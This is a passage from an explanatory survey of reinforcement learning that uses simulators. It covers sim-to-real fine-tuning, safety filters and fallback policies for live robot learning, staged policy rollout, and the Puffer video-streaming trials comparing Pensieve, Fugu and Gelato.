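Part of the advantage comes from the simulator's ability to produce many more demonstrations. On the banana task, a policy that imitated 20 human demonstrations succeeded 65 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for one that imitated 20 simulated demonstrations. With 1,000 simulated demonstrations, success rose to 75 per cent. The experiments used fixed objects and backgrounds, and a person reset the scene and judged success, so the saving in human work was smaller than the saving in human demonstrations.

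### Using the simulator to score live actions

A robot that receives a reward only at the end of a task has to work out which of its many actions helped. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, make this easier with the value function V_sim learned in simulation. During live learning, they replace the reward r with

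r + γV_sim(s′) − V_sim(s)

Suppose a robot is pushing a puck towards the edge of a table and gets no ordinary reward until the puck reaches it. V_sim is 50 for the present state, 60 if the puck moves further forward, and 40 if it slips sideways. With γ = 0.99, the push forward scores 0.99 × 60 − 50 = 9.4 and the slip scores 0.99 × 40 − 50 = −10.4. The robot gets this feedback after a single step. If the real values were all half as large, the two actions would still rank in the same order, so V_sim can be useful even when its estimates of the return are quite wrong in size.

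The method also shortens the *horizon* H, the number of steps over which the live stage adds up rewards. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V_sim(s_H) − V_sim(s₀)

The real robot therefore only has to learn the next H steps, and the simulator's value estimate, V_sim, covers everything after that. If H were very large, γ^H would be almost zero and V_sim would barely influence the choice of actions. Yin and colleagues used H = 1 with Soft Actor-Critic and H = 4 with the planning algorithm TDMPC-2.

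This works if V_sim is *improvable* on the real system, meaning that in every state some real action satisfies

r + γE[V_sim(s′)] ≥ V_sim(s)

Unmodelled friction doesn't necessarily violate this condition, because the real motor may be able to push harder and reach the same next state. But the condition fails if the simulated arm fits through a gap that is too narrow for the real one, because following V_sim then leads the real arm into the gap, where no action makes progress. If the condition holds and H is small, the policy's shortfall is at most of order γ^H ε, where ε is the largest error in V_sim, leaving out errors in any learned model. An earlier bound that didn't assume the condition was larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ^H), which is 100 for γ = 0.99 and H = 1.

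The experiments covered five tasks on a Franka arm: hammering a nail, inserting a table leg, and pushing a puck, a towel and a soft toy ball. The simulator modelled the towel and the ball as rigid pucks. Policies transferred directly from simulation did poorly on all five tasks, even with domain randomisation or system identification. The method reached 100 per cent success at hammering and pushing within an hour of live training, and 70 per cent at inserting the leg within two hours. It needed up to ten times fewer real samples than the alternatives, which included ordinary continued training with Soft Actor-Critic, TDMPC-2 and IQL. Using the new reward without the short horizon also worked less well, so the saving depends on both.

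The hours cover the training runs but not the preparation. Yin and colleagues found all the methods time-consuming to tune on the real robot, and theirs also needed separate measurements of where the objects were. *Simulation Distillation*, by some of the same researchers, works from raw sensor data and so doesn't need those measurements. Like the earlier method, it keeps the simulator's value estimates fixed. On two handling tasks and two walking tasks, 15 to 30 minutes of real data improved performance substantially.

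### Saving demonstrations

If people would otherwise demonstrate the task, the useful measure is how many demonstrations the simulator replaces. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, had a cheap robot arm move a chess king between two squares named in an instruction. They trained the vision-language-action model π0.5 on real demonstrations, either directly or after 10,000 simulated ones. Each resulting policy made 25 attempts on the real arm:

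| Real demonstrations | Successes with simulated training first | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 7 | 0 |
| 128 | 18 | 2 |
| 256 | 14 to 17 | 5 to 10 |

A policy trained first in simulation did about as well with 32 real demonstrations as a policy without that training did with 256, which suggests that it needed roughly an eighth as many. This estimate is uncertain because each setting had only one training run, and 25 attempts are too few to show that 18 successes is really better than 14. The time saved was also modest, since all 256 demonstrations contained only about half an hour of motion.

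These policies learned by imitation and had no live stage. Kripner and Straka also tried to improve them in simulation, using the policies' own attempts. They retrained on successful attempts, labelled good and bad actions, added automatic corrections and used reinforcement learning to adjust the actions. None of these methods gave a measurable improvement, so a reasonable starting policy doesn't guarantee that further practice will help.

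### When there is little to save

*A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that a simulator isn't needed. A four-legged Unitree A1 robot learned to walk from scratch in the real world in about 20 minutes, using fewer than 20,000 time steps, or 17 minutes of data. It did so in all four runs on flat foam tiles, and also learned to walk on a memory-foam mattress, loose bark, a lawn and a hiking trail.

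The algorithm was a version of Soft Actor-Critic that made 20 critic updates between actions and used standard methods to keep the critic's estimates stable. For comparison, Smith and colleagues list an earlier two-stage experiment on the same type of robot, which used a million simulated steps and then 22,500 real ones. The tasks and algorithms differed, but the simulated stage produced no obvious saving in live experience, so better live learning can evidently save as much experience as a simulator does.

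The 20 minutes don't include some earlier work, though. Smith and colleagues used a simulator to help choose the range of leg movements and the damping of the joints, and they reused an existing policy for getting up after a fall. They also had to correct the reward after the robot learned to dive onto its head, which counted as fast forward motion because speed was measured in the direction the robot's body was pointing. The resulting policy was for walking forward on one kind of ground. The simulator-trained A1 policy they cite for comparison was trained for 1.2 billion steps, equivalent to about four and a half months of experience, and could cross many kinds of terrain without further training. Learning from scratch is therefore most attractive for a narrow task on a robot that can fall safely.

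More simulation might even be harmful. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning for the Coordination of Distributed Energy Resources*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) warn that too many simulated episodes "risk overfitting to the simulation" and make later adaptation harder. Their policy controlled a small power grid with a solar panel, a wind turbine, a diesel generator, a battery and a cooling system. The policy first imitated demonstrations, then trained in a simplified simulator and finally in the "real" environment.

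That "real" environment was itself a simulation, with more detailed models of the battery and the room temperature. The warning about overfitting is based on preliminary tests in which 2,000 to 4,000 simulated episodes worked well, but Deng and colleagues give no results for longer training. In their main experiment, 3,000 simulated episodes improved both the starting performance and the final result. Overfitting is plausible, but this study is weak evidence for it.

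### Learning where to look

A simulator that is too inaccurate to provide the final policy can still save live experience, because it can show the robot how to reach informative situations. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a certain class of problems. In a simplified version of its example, a lock has two buttons and 20 steps, and the large reward is available only after 19 left presses in a row. The simulator is correct about those 19 steps but shows no large reward at the last one, so the best policy in simulation always presses the right button.

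Random pressing reaches the last step, where the reward is, in one attempt out of 2¹⁹, or 524,288. Starting from the simulator's best policy makes this worse. If that policy presses a random button 20 per cent of the time, it presses left with probability 0.1 at each step, and the chance of 19 left presses is one in 10¹⁹. If the offline stage instead trains several policies to reach as many different states as possible, one of them learns to press left every time and reaches the last step of the real lock on its first attempt. The saving is exponential because the search through the sequences happens in the simulator.

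The general theorem makes four assumptions:

- The simulator's error per step, measured as in the simulation lemma, is at most ε_sim.
- Both systems are *low-rank*, which means that d numbers describing a state and action are enough to determine the probabilities of what happens next. The learner knows these numbers, called *features*, for the simulator but not for the real system.
- Some policy can reach every direction in the simulator's feature space. A number λ measures how well policies can cover the hardest direction.
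- The functions available for estimating values can represent the targets that the critic's training produces.

For a task with H steps and A possible actions, the simulator's error must also satisfy

ε_sim ≤ λ / (64dHA³)

The number of live attempts needed then grows as a power of H instead of exponentially. The robot must still act randomly for part of each attempt, because states that look alike in the simulator may differ in reality. But the exploration policies bring it to within roughly log H steps of the states that matter. A random search over k steps with two actions takes about 2^k attempts, which is about H attempts when k is log₂ H.

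The proof requires a much more accurate simulator than the lock example suggests. For the 20-step lock, Wagenmaker and colleagues need a simulator error of at most 1 in 163,840 per step. By their version of the simulation lemma, directly transferring the best simulated policy would then lose at most 0.005 in total reward, on a task where each step can earn a reward of up to 1. The guaranteed saving therefore applies only to closing that small gap. The bound on live attempts also contains H¹⁶, which for 20 steps is about 6.6 × 10²⁰, far more than 2¹⁹. The theorem describes how the number of live attempts needed grows as tasks get longer, but it can't predict that number for a real robot.

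An experiment with a real Franka arm gives better practical support. The task was to push a puck to the edge of a surface. The researchers trained 15 exploration policies in simulation, rewarding them for making progress on the task and for behaving differently from one another. Soft Actor-Critic learned the task in all six runs when these policies collected the live data, but all six runs failed when the arm instead collected data with the simulator's best policy and continued training it. The exploration policies were not precise enough to solve the task themselves, but they moved the puck more often, which gave the learner more useful data.

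### When the simulator pays for itself

The saving has to cover the cost of the offline stage. A simulator is worth building if

live episodes saved × cost per episode > cost of building and using the simulator

The work needed to prepare the simulated stage varies widely. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (2026) reports that matching an existing simulator's camera view, table and background to a real workspace took about 30 minutes. For *Pre-training Visual Dexterity in Simulation* (2026), five operators spent a week recording 75 hours of simulated demonstrations, and each new task still required one to two hours of real robot data. Simulating a whole factory process could take far more work.

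Suppose a factory's robot arm would take 3,000 live episodes to learn to insert a part from scratch, but only 500 after training in simulation. If each live episode costs £4 in staff time and wear, the first stage saves 2,500 × £4 = £10,000. With a simulator that costs £8,000, the net saving is £2,000.

If a better algorithm reduces the live episodes needed to 1,200 from scratch and 400 after simulation, the saving falls to 800 × £4 = £3,200, which is less than the simulator costs. But early attempts from scratch are also the most likely to damage equipment. If one in 50 of the avoided episodes would have broken a £400 gripper, each avoided episode saves another £8 on average. The total saving is then 800 × £12 = £9,600, which is more than the simulator costs.

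Reusing the simulator for other parts can also make it pay for itself. If adapting it to each further part costs £1,000 and saves another £3,200, it does so from the fourth part onwards, even without any broken grippers.

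## How is harm limited while the policy learns on the live system?

A policy that always repeats its best known action learns nothing about the alternatives, so it has to try other actions during the live stage. A robot arm may have to grip harder, move faster or approach from a new angle, and some of these attempts can crack a part or hit a person. Training in simulation first removes the clumsiest attempts, but the policy still has to experiment. As and colleagues relied on people for safety as well as resets.

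### A limit on the average

Engineers usually give harm its own number. Besides the reward, each step has a *cost*, for instance 1 whenever the robot touches an obstacle and 0 otherwise. *Constrained reinforcement learning* then looks for the policy π that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the expected discounted sum of rewards, J_c is the same sum for costs, and d is the budget. With a separate cost, nobody has to decide how much reward a collision is worth, and the policy can't make up for collisions by working faster.

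However, J_c is an average over episodes. Ignoring the discount, a policy meets a budget of 1 if it brushes one obstacle in every episode, or if it has no cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 100 in one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the budget with a stricter condition, which requires the probability of ever entering a failure state to be zero. Engineers can guarantee this only if they can bound how badly the system might behave.

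Many standard algorithms also aim to meet the constraint only by the end of training. That is fine in a simulator, but in the live stage every intermediate policy acts on the real system. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) therefore requires J_c ≤ d for the policy used in each episode. This still limits only an average, but it applies throughout learning.

### Filters that replace unsafe actions

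A *safety filter* sits between the policy and the motors. It passes safe actions through unchanged and replaces unsafe ones. The simplest kind is a fixed limit, such as an allowed range for a heating valve. Moving machines need more, because a joint still inside its range may already be moving too fast to stop before leaving it.

A *control barrier function* h takes this into account. It is positive in safe states and zero at the limit, and the filter only permits actions for which

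dh/dt ≥ −λh

The value of h can fall quickly while it is large, but it must fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative. For a joint turning at speed v with a speed limit v_max, h is v_max − v, and the condition on the acceleration a becomes

a ≤ λ(v_max − v)

With λ = 10 per second and a limit of 2 radians per second, a joint turning at 1 radian per second may accelerate by up to 10 radians per second squared. At 1.9 radians per second, it may accelerate by only 1. Limits on the joint's position q lead to a similar rule that makes it brake in advance:

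a ≤ (λ²/4)(q_max − q) − λv

If the joint is 0.2 radians from its end stop and approaching at 1 radian per second, the right-hand side is 5 − 10 = −5, so the joint must decelerate at 5 radians per second squared or more.

Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, applied such rules to a Unitree H1 humanoid with 19 joints. At each control step, their filter finds the accelerations that satisfy all the limits while staying as close as possible to the policy's command. This takes about a third of a millisecond. One version of the filter keeps the motor torques close to the commanded ones, and another does the same for the resulting accelerations. The policy had trained with penalties for breaking limits and did not learn on the real robot. The numbers of violations per second were:

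| Limit | Policy alone | Filter matching torques | Filter matching accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total on the real robot | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Total in simulation | 3.14 | 0 | 0 |

The paper's headline reduction of 92 per cent comes almost entirely from torque, where clipping the commands at the limit would also have worked. Speed violations fell by a quarter with one version of the filter and rose with the other. The filter was more clearly useful on a Kinova robot arm. When the arm started from an unfamiliar posture, the unfiltered policy exceeded a joint limit and triggered an emergency shutdown, while both versions of the filter kept the arm within its limits.

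A filter protects only against the dangers its constraints cover, and none of the humanoid's limits concerned balance. In simulated tests with fast walking commands, the unfiltered policy typically broke a joint or collision limit within 2.6 seconds. The filtered policy broke none, but every attempt ended in a fall after about three seconds. On rough simulated ground, the limits sometimes conflicted, so no action satisfied all of them and the guarantee no longer applied.

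### When the filter's model is wrong

Both versions eliminated every violation in simulation but not on the real robot, because the filter's model did not match the robot exactly. The filter needs the robot's mass to predict the acceleration that a torque will cause, and the manufacturer's model had the mass wrong by more than eight kilograms, over a tenth of the robot's weight. Muraccioli and colleagues improved the model but could not make it exact, and they used it both to train the policy and to run the filter. Any filter built on the simulator's dynamics can be wrong in the same situations as the policy it is meant to correct.

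Their analysis also bounds the violation. If the real acceleration can differ from the predicted one by up to δ, then h can eventually fall as low as −δ/λ. With δ = 2 and λ = 10, the joint may exceed its speed limit by 0.2 radians per second. Engineers can add a *robust margin* by setting the filter's limit 0.2 radians per second below the real one. But they have to know δ, and a cautious guess makes the margin wider.

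Wide safety margins slow learning. Suppose a policy is learning how grip force affects success from noisy trials. The effect is easier to see when the forces it tries are further apart, so if a margin halves the range of forces, the policy needs about four times as many trials to estimate the slope equally well. If the margin excludes the best force, the policy will never find it.

In principle, a filter need not reduce the policy's final performance. Oh and colleagues consider a perfect filter, which blocks an action only if it could take the system out of the largest region in which failure is always avoidable. Ordinary learning algorithms can then treat the system and the filter together as a single environment. The best policy in that environment, used with the same filter, gets as much reward as the best safe policy without one. This result assumes a perfect filter, so it doesn't apply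 to one with a wide safety margin, and it doesn't cover how long learning takes.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, note that adding a safety filter only after training often worsens performance, because the policy has not learned to account for it. Training with the filter improved performance in their experiments, which included a real Crazyflie drone.

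Data from the real system can replace part of the margin. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, used a filter to steer a Unitree G1 humanoid around obstacles. The filter treated the robot as a point that moves exactly at the commanded velocity, which a walking robot doesn't do. As a result, the robot either hit the obstacle or was so cautious that it took almost twice as long to reach the goal. The researchers then recorded about six minutes of real walking and trained a network to predict how far the robot would deviate from its commands. The new filter requires

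h(expected next position) − c × (variance of the deviation) ≥ α × h(current position)

where c depends on the shape of h, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that they calculate from the risk they are willing to accept. The margin is now wide where the robot's movements are unpredictable and narrow elsewhere. With this filter, the robot walked past the obstacles without touching them, although the paper gives no collision rate for the real robot.

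The walking policy did not learn on the live robot in these experiments. The recorded deviations depend on both the robot and its policy, so if the policy kept learning, the engineers would have to keep updating the filter with new data.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) notes that valid barrier functions are difficult to design for complex robots, especially if the safety-relevant information comes from a camera. Its method instead learns from camera and lidar data which states are safe. It builds on *reachability* analysis, which determines the states from which the system can still avoid failure.

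### A trusted policy in reserve

A second policy can also take over when the learning policy gets into danger. SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, uses a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on logs. The learning policy remains in control as long as

cost so far + γᵗ × Q_c(s, a) < d

The first term is the discounted cost of the episode up to the current step t. Q_c(s, a) is a pessimistic prediction of the cost of taking action a now and then following the trusted policy. The check happens before each action, so the learning policy can only take actions after which the trusted policy can still finish the episode within the budget.

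SOOPER makes these predictions with several networks that model the real system, and it raises the predicted cost wherever the networks disagree. Suppose the budget is 10, the episode has already cost 4, and the learning policy is about to steer a car close to an obstacle. If the predicted further cost is 3 after discounting, the total of 7 is within the budget and the car goes ahead. If disagreement between the networks added another 4, the total would be 11 and the trusted policy would take over.

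Between live episodes, the learning policy practises in the learned model. A practice run ends whenever the trusted policy would take over, and the learning policy then receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the trusted policy would still have earned. This gives the learning policy a reason to avoid takeovers when it can safely do better. It also receives a bonus for visiting states that the networks are unsure about. As live data from those states accumulate, the margin added for uncertainty shrinks and the learning policy gets more freedom.

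Wendl and colleagues prove that this keeps every episode's expected cost within the budget with high probability. The proof assumes that the trusted policy is safe on the real system, that the model's error estimates are correct, and that the dynamics are smooth. If the trusted policy comes from a simulator, the first assumption requires a known limit on the reality gap. In practice, SOOPER estimates the model's error from how much its networks disagree, and this estimate can be too low if they all make the same mistake.

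A full two-stage experiment tested SOOPER on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The trusted policy came from a simple physics simulator. On average over five random seeds, the car roughly doubled the trusted policy's reward and stayed within the cost budget throughout learning. SOOPER also kept to the budget in five simulated tasks with altered dynamics.

The fallback can also be a conventional controller. In *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a one-tenth-scale race car entirely on the real track, with no offline stage. The policy could only adjust the conventional controller's commands, changing the steering by up to 0.15 radians and lowering the speed by up to 0.5 metres per second or raising it by up to 2. If the car left the track or pointed too far away from the planned line, the conventional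 controller steered it back and learning resumed.

The limit on the car's heading widened by a fixed amount after each successful lap and narrowed by the same amount each time the car crossed the track boundary. After 20 minutes of training, lap times were up to 11.5 per cent shorter than those of the best earlier controller. Adjusting a limit by trial and error is acceptable only if violations do little harm. Here, a run-off area separated the track boundary from the physical barriers.

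### A person at the controls

People can recognise many kinds of trouble that a cost function leaves out. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) introduced HIL-SERL, in which an operator watches the robot and takes over with a 3D mouse when necessary. The method builds on RLPD. It has no simulated stage, so learning starts on the real robot, with 20 to 30 human demonstrations in a separate buffer.

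When the operator takes over, the corrections go into both the demonstration buffer and the replay buffer, while the policy's own actions go only into the replay buffer. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstration buffer, as in RLPD, so the corrections strongly influence training. The policy doesn't have to copy them, as it would in imitation learning, because the critic can learn that another action works better. Luo and colleagues advise against long interventions that carry the robot all the way to success, since these make the critic overestimate state values early in training.

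The tasks included inserting a memory card into a computer, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt. After training, the policies succeeded in all 100 test attempts at each individual task. The timing belt took 6 hours of training, and the other tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours. Policies that imitated similar amounts of human data succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per attempt, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL.

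To measure the effect of the corrections, the researchers also trained with 200 demonstrations and no corrections. Success fell to 48 per cent for the memory card and to zero for a car dashboard, but stayed at 100 per cent for flipping an object in a pan. These results show that corrections speed up learning, but they don't measure how much damage the corrections prevent. The only evidence on damage is that the assembled computer started up in one demonstration. A separate low-level controller also restricted the robot's movements during contact, so the operator was not the only protection.

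The method assumes that a person can watch constantly and react in time, which isn't realistic for fast movements. Luo and colleagues used no live corrections when a robot learned to use a whip to knock a block out of a Jenga tower.

Newer methods are designed to reduce the human work. *Res-HIL* (2026) uses human corrections to improve a partly trained policy. On five insertion and cable tasks, its final success rate was at least 88 per cent, while HIL-SERL never solved the two cable tasks. Res-HIL succeeded 92 per cent of the time on one of those two after ten minutes of live training. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the operator's interventions with automatic ones. On five of six tasks, it reached perfect success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL. Both comparisons measure learning speed rather than safety.

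### Testing a policy before release

*Off-policy evaluation* estimates how well a new policy would perform from records of an old one, so no one has to run the new policy. The classic method is *importance weighting*. It multiplies the return of each recorded episode by the product, over all its steps, of

probability of the action under the new policy / probability under the old policy

Suppose a robot can move fast or slowly at each step. The old policy moved fast 40 per cent of the time, and the new one would move fast 60 per cent of the time, so each fast step has a ratio of 1.5. In an episode of 20 fast steps, the ratios multiply to about 3,300, so the episode counts as much as 3,300 ordinary ones. Such episodes are extremely rare, and the estimate depends heavily on whether the log contains one.

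The usual rule of thumb for estimating how much information remains is to divide the number of episodes by the average squared weight. In this example, that average is about 1.17 for one step and 22 for 20 steps, so 1,000 recorded episodes are about as informative as 46 episodes run with the new policy. Over 100 steps, the average is about 5 million, and the log contains almost no useful information. The method also can't evaluate an action that the old policy never took. Uni-O4 instead compares policies with a learned model, which avoids the huge weights but introduces its own errors.

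Engineers eventually have to run the new policy on the real system, and even a long series of successes there leaves doubt about its failure rate. If a policy fails with probability p, it completes n independent episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5 per cent, which is roughly 3/n. After 300 episodes without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be about 1 per cent, or 100 failures a day on a system that runs 10,000 episodes a day. HIL-SERL's 100 successes in 100 attempts on each task are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3 per cent. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 episodes without a failure.

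The calculation also assumes that the test conditions match those in use and that the policy doesn't change. A policy that is still learning changes with every update, so earlier successes are only indirect evidence about its current version. One solution is to let a copy continue learning and release only frozen versions that have passed the tests.

### Releasing it in stages

Services that run many similar episodes can introduce each fixed version gradually. In *shadow running*, the new policy receives live observations and computes its actions, but the old policy remains in control. This reveals crashes, slow responses and absurd commands at almost no risk. It can't show the effects of the new policy's actions, because every new observation results from the old policy's actions.

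The next step is a small randomised trial. Suppose the old policy fails in 1 per cent of 10,000 daily episodes, and the new one controls a random 1 per cent of them, or 100 a day. After ten days, the engineers would expect 10 failures if the new policy is as good as the old one and 20 if it fails twice as often. If they stop the trial at 17 failures, they detect the worse policy almost four times out of five and wrongly reject an equally good one about 3 per cent of the time. Testing the worse policy causes about 10 extra failures over the whole trial, whereas using it for every episode would cause 100 extra failures a day. Episodes must be assigned at random, since a policy that gets only easy cases will look better than it is.

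If the trial goes badly, the engineers *roll back* to the old policy. They should also save the critic, the replay buffer and the optimiser state so that learning can resume from the same point. A rollback only helps if they notice the harm quickly and can undo it. In a heated house, the first sign may be a resident's complaint of discomfort, and in a coding assistant it may be a worse score in the checks before a release. A rollback can't repair a broken gripper, so robots still need filters, fallback policies or human supervision during the trial.

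Automatic rollback can also stop useful learning. Rolling back at every early drop in performance would have ended many of the 24 simulated runs described earlier before the policy recovered. The engineers therefore have to decide in advance how large a drop they can tolerate and for how long, based on how serious a failure would be.

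## Where has training in simulation failed in reality?

A randomised trial can show that a policy that scores very well in simulation is no better than a simple rule. *Learning in situ* (Yan, Ayers and colleagues, 2020) describes such a trial, which Stanford University researchers ran on Puffer, a free website that streams six American television channels. They compared five ways of controlling video quality, including Pensieve, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator.

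### Choosing the next two seconds of video

Puffer cuts each programme into chunks of about two seconds and compresses every chunk in ten versions. The blurriest needs about 200 kilobits per second and the sharpest about 5,500. While the viewer watches, the next chunks collect in a buffer that holds up to 15 seconds of video. If the connection slows and the buffer empties, the picture freezes, which is called a *stall*. *Bitrate selection* means choosing a version for each chunk.

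Several of the controllers in the trial scored each chunk as

picture quality − |change in quality| − 100 × seconds stalled

Quality here is measured by SSIM, which compares the compressed picture with the original and which Puffer reports in decibels. Suppose that the last chunk had a quality of 15 and that the buffer holds three seconds of video. A sharp version with a quality of 17 that arrives in 2.9 seconds scores 17 − 2 = 15. A blurrier version with a quality of 14 that arrives in 1.5 seconds scores 14 − 1 = 13. But if the sharp version takes four seconds, the one-second stall lowers its score to −85. A 10 per cent chance of this lowers its average score to 5, so the blurrier version is the better choice. A controller that does well at typical speeds can therefore do badly overall if it misjudges the rare slow moments.

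The simplest controller in the trial, *buffer-based control*, allows larger chunks as the buffer fills. Two others use model predictive control (MPC), which predicts the connection speed from the last five chunks, plans several chunks ahead, sends the first and then plans again. One of them, RobustMPC, is more cautious.

Pensieve chooses the version directly. It learned in a simulator that replays *traces*, recordings of how the speed of real connections varied over time. Yan and colleagues used its inventors' code and advice to train six variants, then picked the best after trying them on a few real networks. Pensieve did not learn any further on Puffer, so this was zero-shot transfer.

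The Stanford team's controller, Fugu, combines MPC with a neural network that predicts how long each version of a chunk will take to arrive. The network gives probabilities for 21 ranges of arrival time, so the planner can account for unlikely but serious delays. The team retrained the network every day on Puffer's records from the previous 14 days. This is supervised learning, so Fugu uses data from the live system but does no reinforcement learning.

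### Thirteen years of television

For about eight months in 2019, Puffer assigned each viewing session at random to one of the five controllers, without telling the viewer which. The main analysis covers 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of viewing:

| Controller | Time stalled | Picture quality |
|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 dB |
| MPC | 0.22% | 16.61 dB |
| Buffer-based control | 0.19% | 16.56 dB |
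| Pensieve | 0.17% | 16.26 dB |
| RobustMPC | 0.12% | 16.01 dB |

Pensieve had slightly fewer stalls than buffer-based control (a stall figure of 0.17 against 0.19) but a worse picture. The difference in stalls may be chance, because only 4 per cent of streams stalled at all, so a few bad connections can shift a controller's average. Pensieve's stall figure was only 11 per cent lower, while the margin of error on each figure was 13 to 21 per cent, even with about two and a half years of viewing per controller.

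Fugu was the only controller that clearly beat buffer-based control on both measures. Its viewers stayed 5 to 9 per cent longer on average. This difference came entirely from sessions longer than three hours, and Yan and colleagues admit they don't fully understand it.

The results were quite different in an *emulator*, which runs the real video server and real browsers over an artificial connection that replays recorded speeds. Pensieve stalled least of all the controllers there. The researchers also trained a second copy of Fugu entirely on emulator data and gave it to some of Puffer's viewers in early 2019. It did far worse than the normal Fugu and worse than every other controller in that comparison. Both copies had the same design, so the training data must have caused the difference.

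### Why better traces were not enough

Unrepresentative training data seems to explain only part of Pensieve's poor performance on Puffer. Its traces came partly from an American broadband survey, whose speeds were distributed very differently from those on Puffer. Yan and colleagues trained a new version on traces from randomly chosen Puffer sessions and tested it in January 2020, in a comparison covering 244,028 streams. It did better than the original Pensieve but still significantly worse than both Fugu and buffer-based control.

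Replaying a trace also leaves out how the connection responds to the controller. The internet's transmission rules raise the sending speed gradually, so a large chunk often travels at a different average speed from a small one. A trace contains only the speeds that resulted from the earlier controller's choices, so a simulator that replays them whatever the new policy does gets the response wrong, even if the recording is perfect. Yan and colleagues also mention varying delays and competing traffic, which their emulator replaced with a constant 40-millisecond delay and a fixed trace.

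Finally, Pensieve's reward counted the average bitrate of each version, whereas the trial measured picture quality. A chunk showing a still studio may look excellent at a bitrate that would make a football match blurry. The other four controllers received the picture quality of every version in advance, so the comparison was not entirely fair to Pensieve. But the wrong reward can't be the whole explanation, because Pensieve's average bitrate was also lower than that of buffer-based control.

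### Could Pensieve have learned on Puffer?

A live stage might have corrected these errors, but learning from viewers would have been extremely slow. Reinforcement learning has to detect whether a slightly different choice leads to a higher reward, and on Puffer the differences between connections hide most such effects. Yan and colleagues calculate that reliably distinguishing two controllers whose true performance differs by 15 per cent takes about two years of total viewing time. Puffer averaged about 60 viewers at a time, so one comparison would use all its traffic for 12 days, and training involves many comparisons. The researchers estimate that YouTube has 60 million simultaneous viewers, enough to collect two years of viewing in about a second.

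Fugu avoids this problem because its network only makes predictions. When a chunk arrives, the system measures how long it took and uses that to correct the prediction, so every chunk provides usable training data even if the viewer never experiences a stall. The planner, which decides what to do with the predictions, needs no training.

Live data alone were not enough. When the neural network predicted only the most likely arrival time instead of probabilities for a range of times, video spent five times as much time stalled. With a simple linear model trained on the same live data, video stalled 2.5 times as much as with the neural network.

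Retraining Fugu every day also made no measurable difference. The team compared the daily retrained version with versions from February, March, April and May 2019 that it had stopped updating. Across a total of 10.7 years of viewing, the retrained version did no better than these earlier ones, some trained up to 11 months before. Representative training data mattered a great deal on Puffer, apparently even when it was months old. The researchers suggest that their viewers' connections may not have changed much.

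### A simulator-trained policy takes the lead

A later result from Puffer is a strong counterexample to its first. *Plume* (Patel, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes Gelato, a controller trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator that replays Puffer's traces. Like Pensieve, Gelato has no live training stage.

They argue that the main problem was the mix of traces. In two months of Puffer data, fewer than 6.5 per cent of the connections were slower on average than the sharpest video required. A policy that trains on randomly chosen traces therefore spends nearly all its time on connections where almost any choice works. Their method, Plume, sorts the traces into clusters with similar characteristics and gives each cluster i the weight

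W_i = 1 / f_i

where f_i is the cluster's share of all traces. With two clusters of 6.5 and 93.5 per cent, 1,000 random training runs would include about 65 slow connections, and 1,000 weighted ones about 500. In a test with two such classes, this improved the policy on slow connections without making it worse overall. Replaying the most surprising transitions more often, a common technique for replay buffers, helped little, because the policy had still collected too little experience on slow connections. Another version of Plume adjusts the weights during training according to how well the policy is doing on each cluster.

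The controller Gelato streamed video on the Puffer platform from October 2022 to October 2023, in a comparison that covered 58.9 years of viewing. When trained with Plume, it spent 78 per cent less time stalled than a February 2019 version of Fugu and 81 per cent less than buffer-based control. Its picture quality was higher by 0.12 and 0.15 decibels respectively. It was the first controller on Puffer to improve both stalling and picture quality by a statistically significant amount. However, its picture quality varied more from chunk to chunk than Fugu's, at 0.77 decibels compared with 0.53.

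The choice of traces explains only part of this success. Without Plume, Gelato had nearly the same picture quality but stalled more than twice as much. In simulation, Plume also improved Pensieve, but not enough to match Gelato. Gelato also differs from Pensieve in its reward, which uses picture quality instead of bitrate, and in its inputs, which include the sizes and qualities of the next five chunks and a longer history of stalls. Much of Pensieve's trouble probably came from its reward and inputs, since both policies learned from replayed traces. Patel and colleagues state that Plume does not address the reality gap itself, because it changes which traces the simulator replays and not how it replays them.

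### The same policies in São Paulo

In UC Irvine's *a new framework for improved video streaming* (2025), Sagar Patel says that Gelato "generalizes to the noise and uncertainty of real-world Internet conditions". The evidence came from one server in California and viewers in the United States.

*Into the Wild* (Hoffman, Dietmüller and colleagues, 2025) tested the claim elsewhere. The researchers put copies of Puffer's software on servers in Zurich, Ohio, São Paulo and Mumbai, and paid 11,156 people in 93 countries to watch. They assigned each viewer a controller at random, as Puffer does. The controllers included both versions of Gelato, buffer-based control and the February 2019 version of Fugu.

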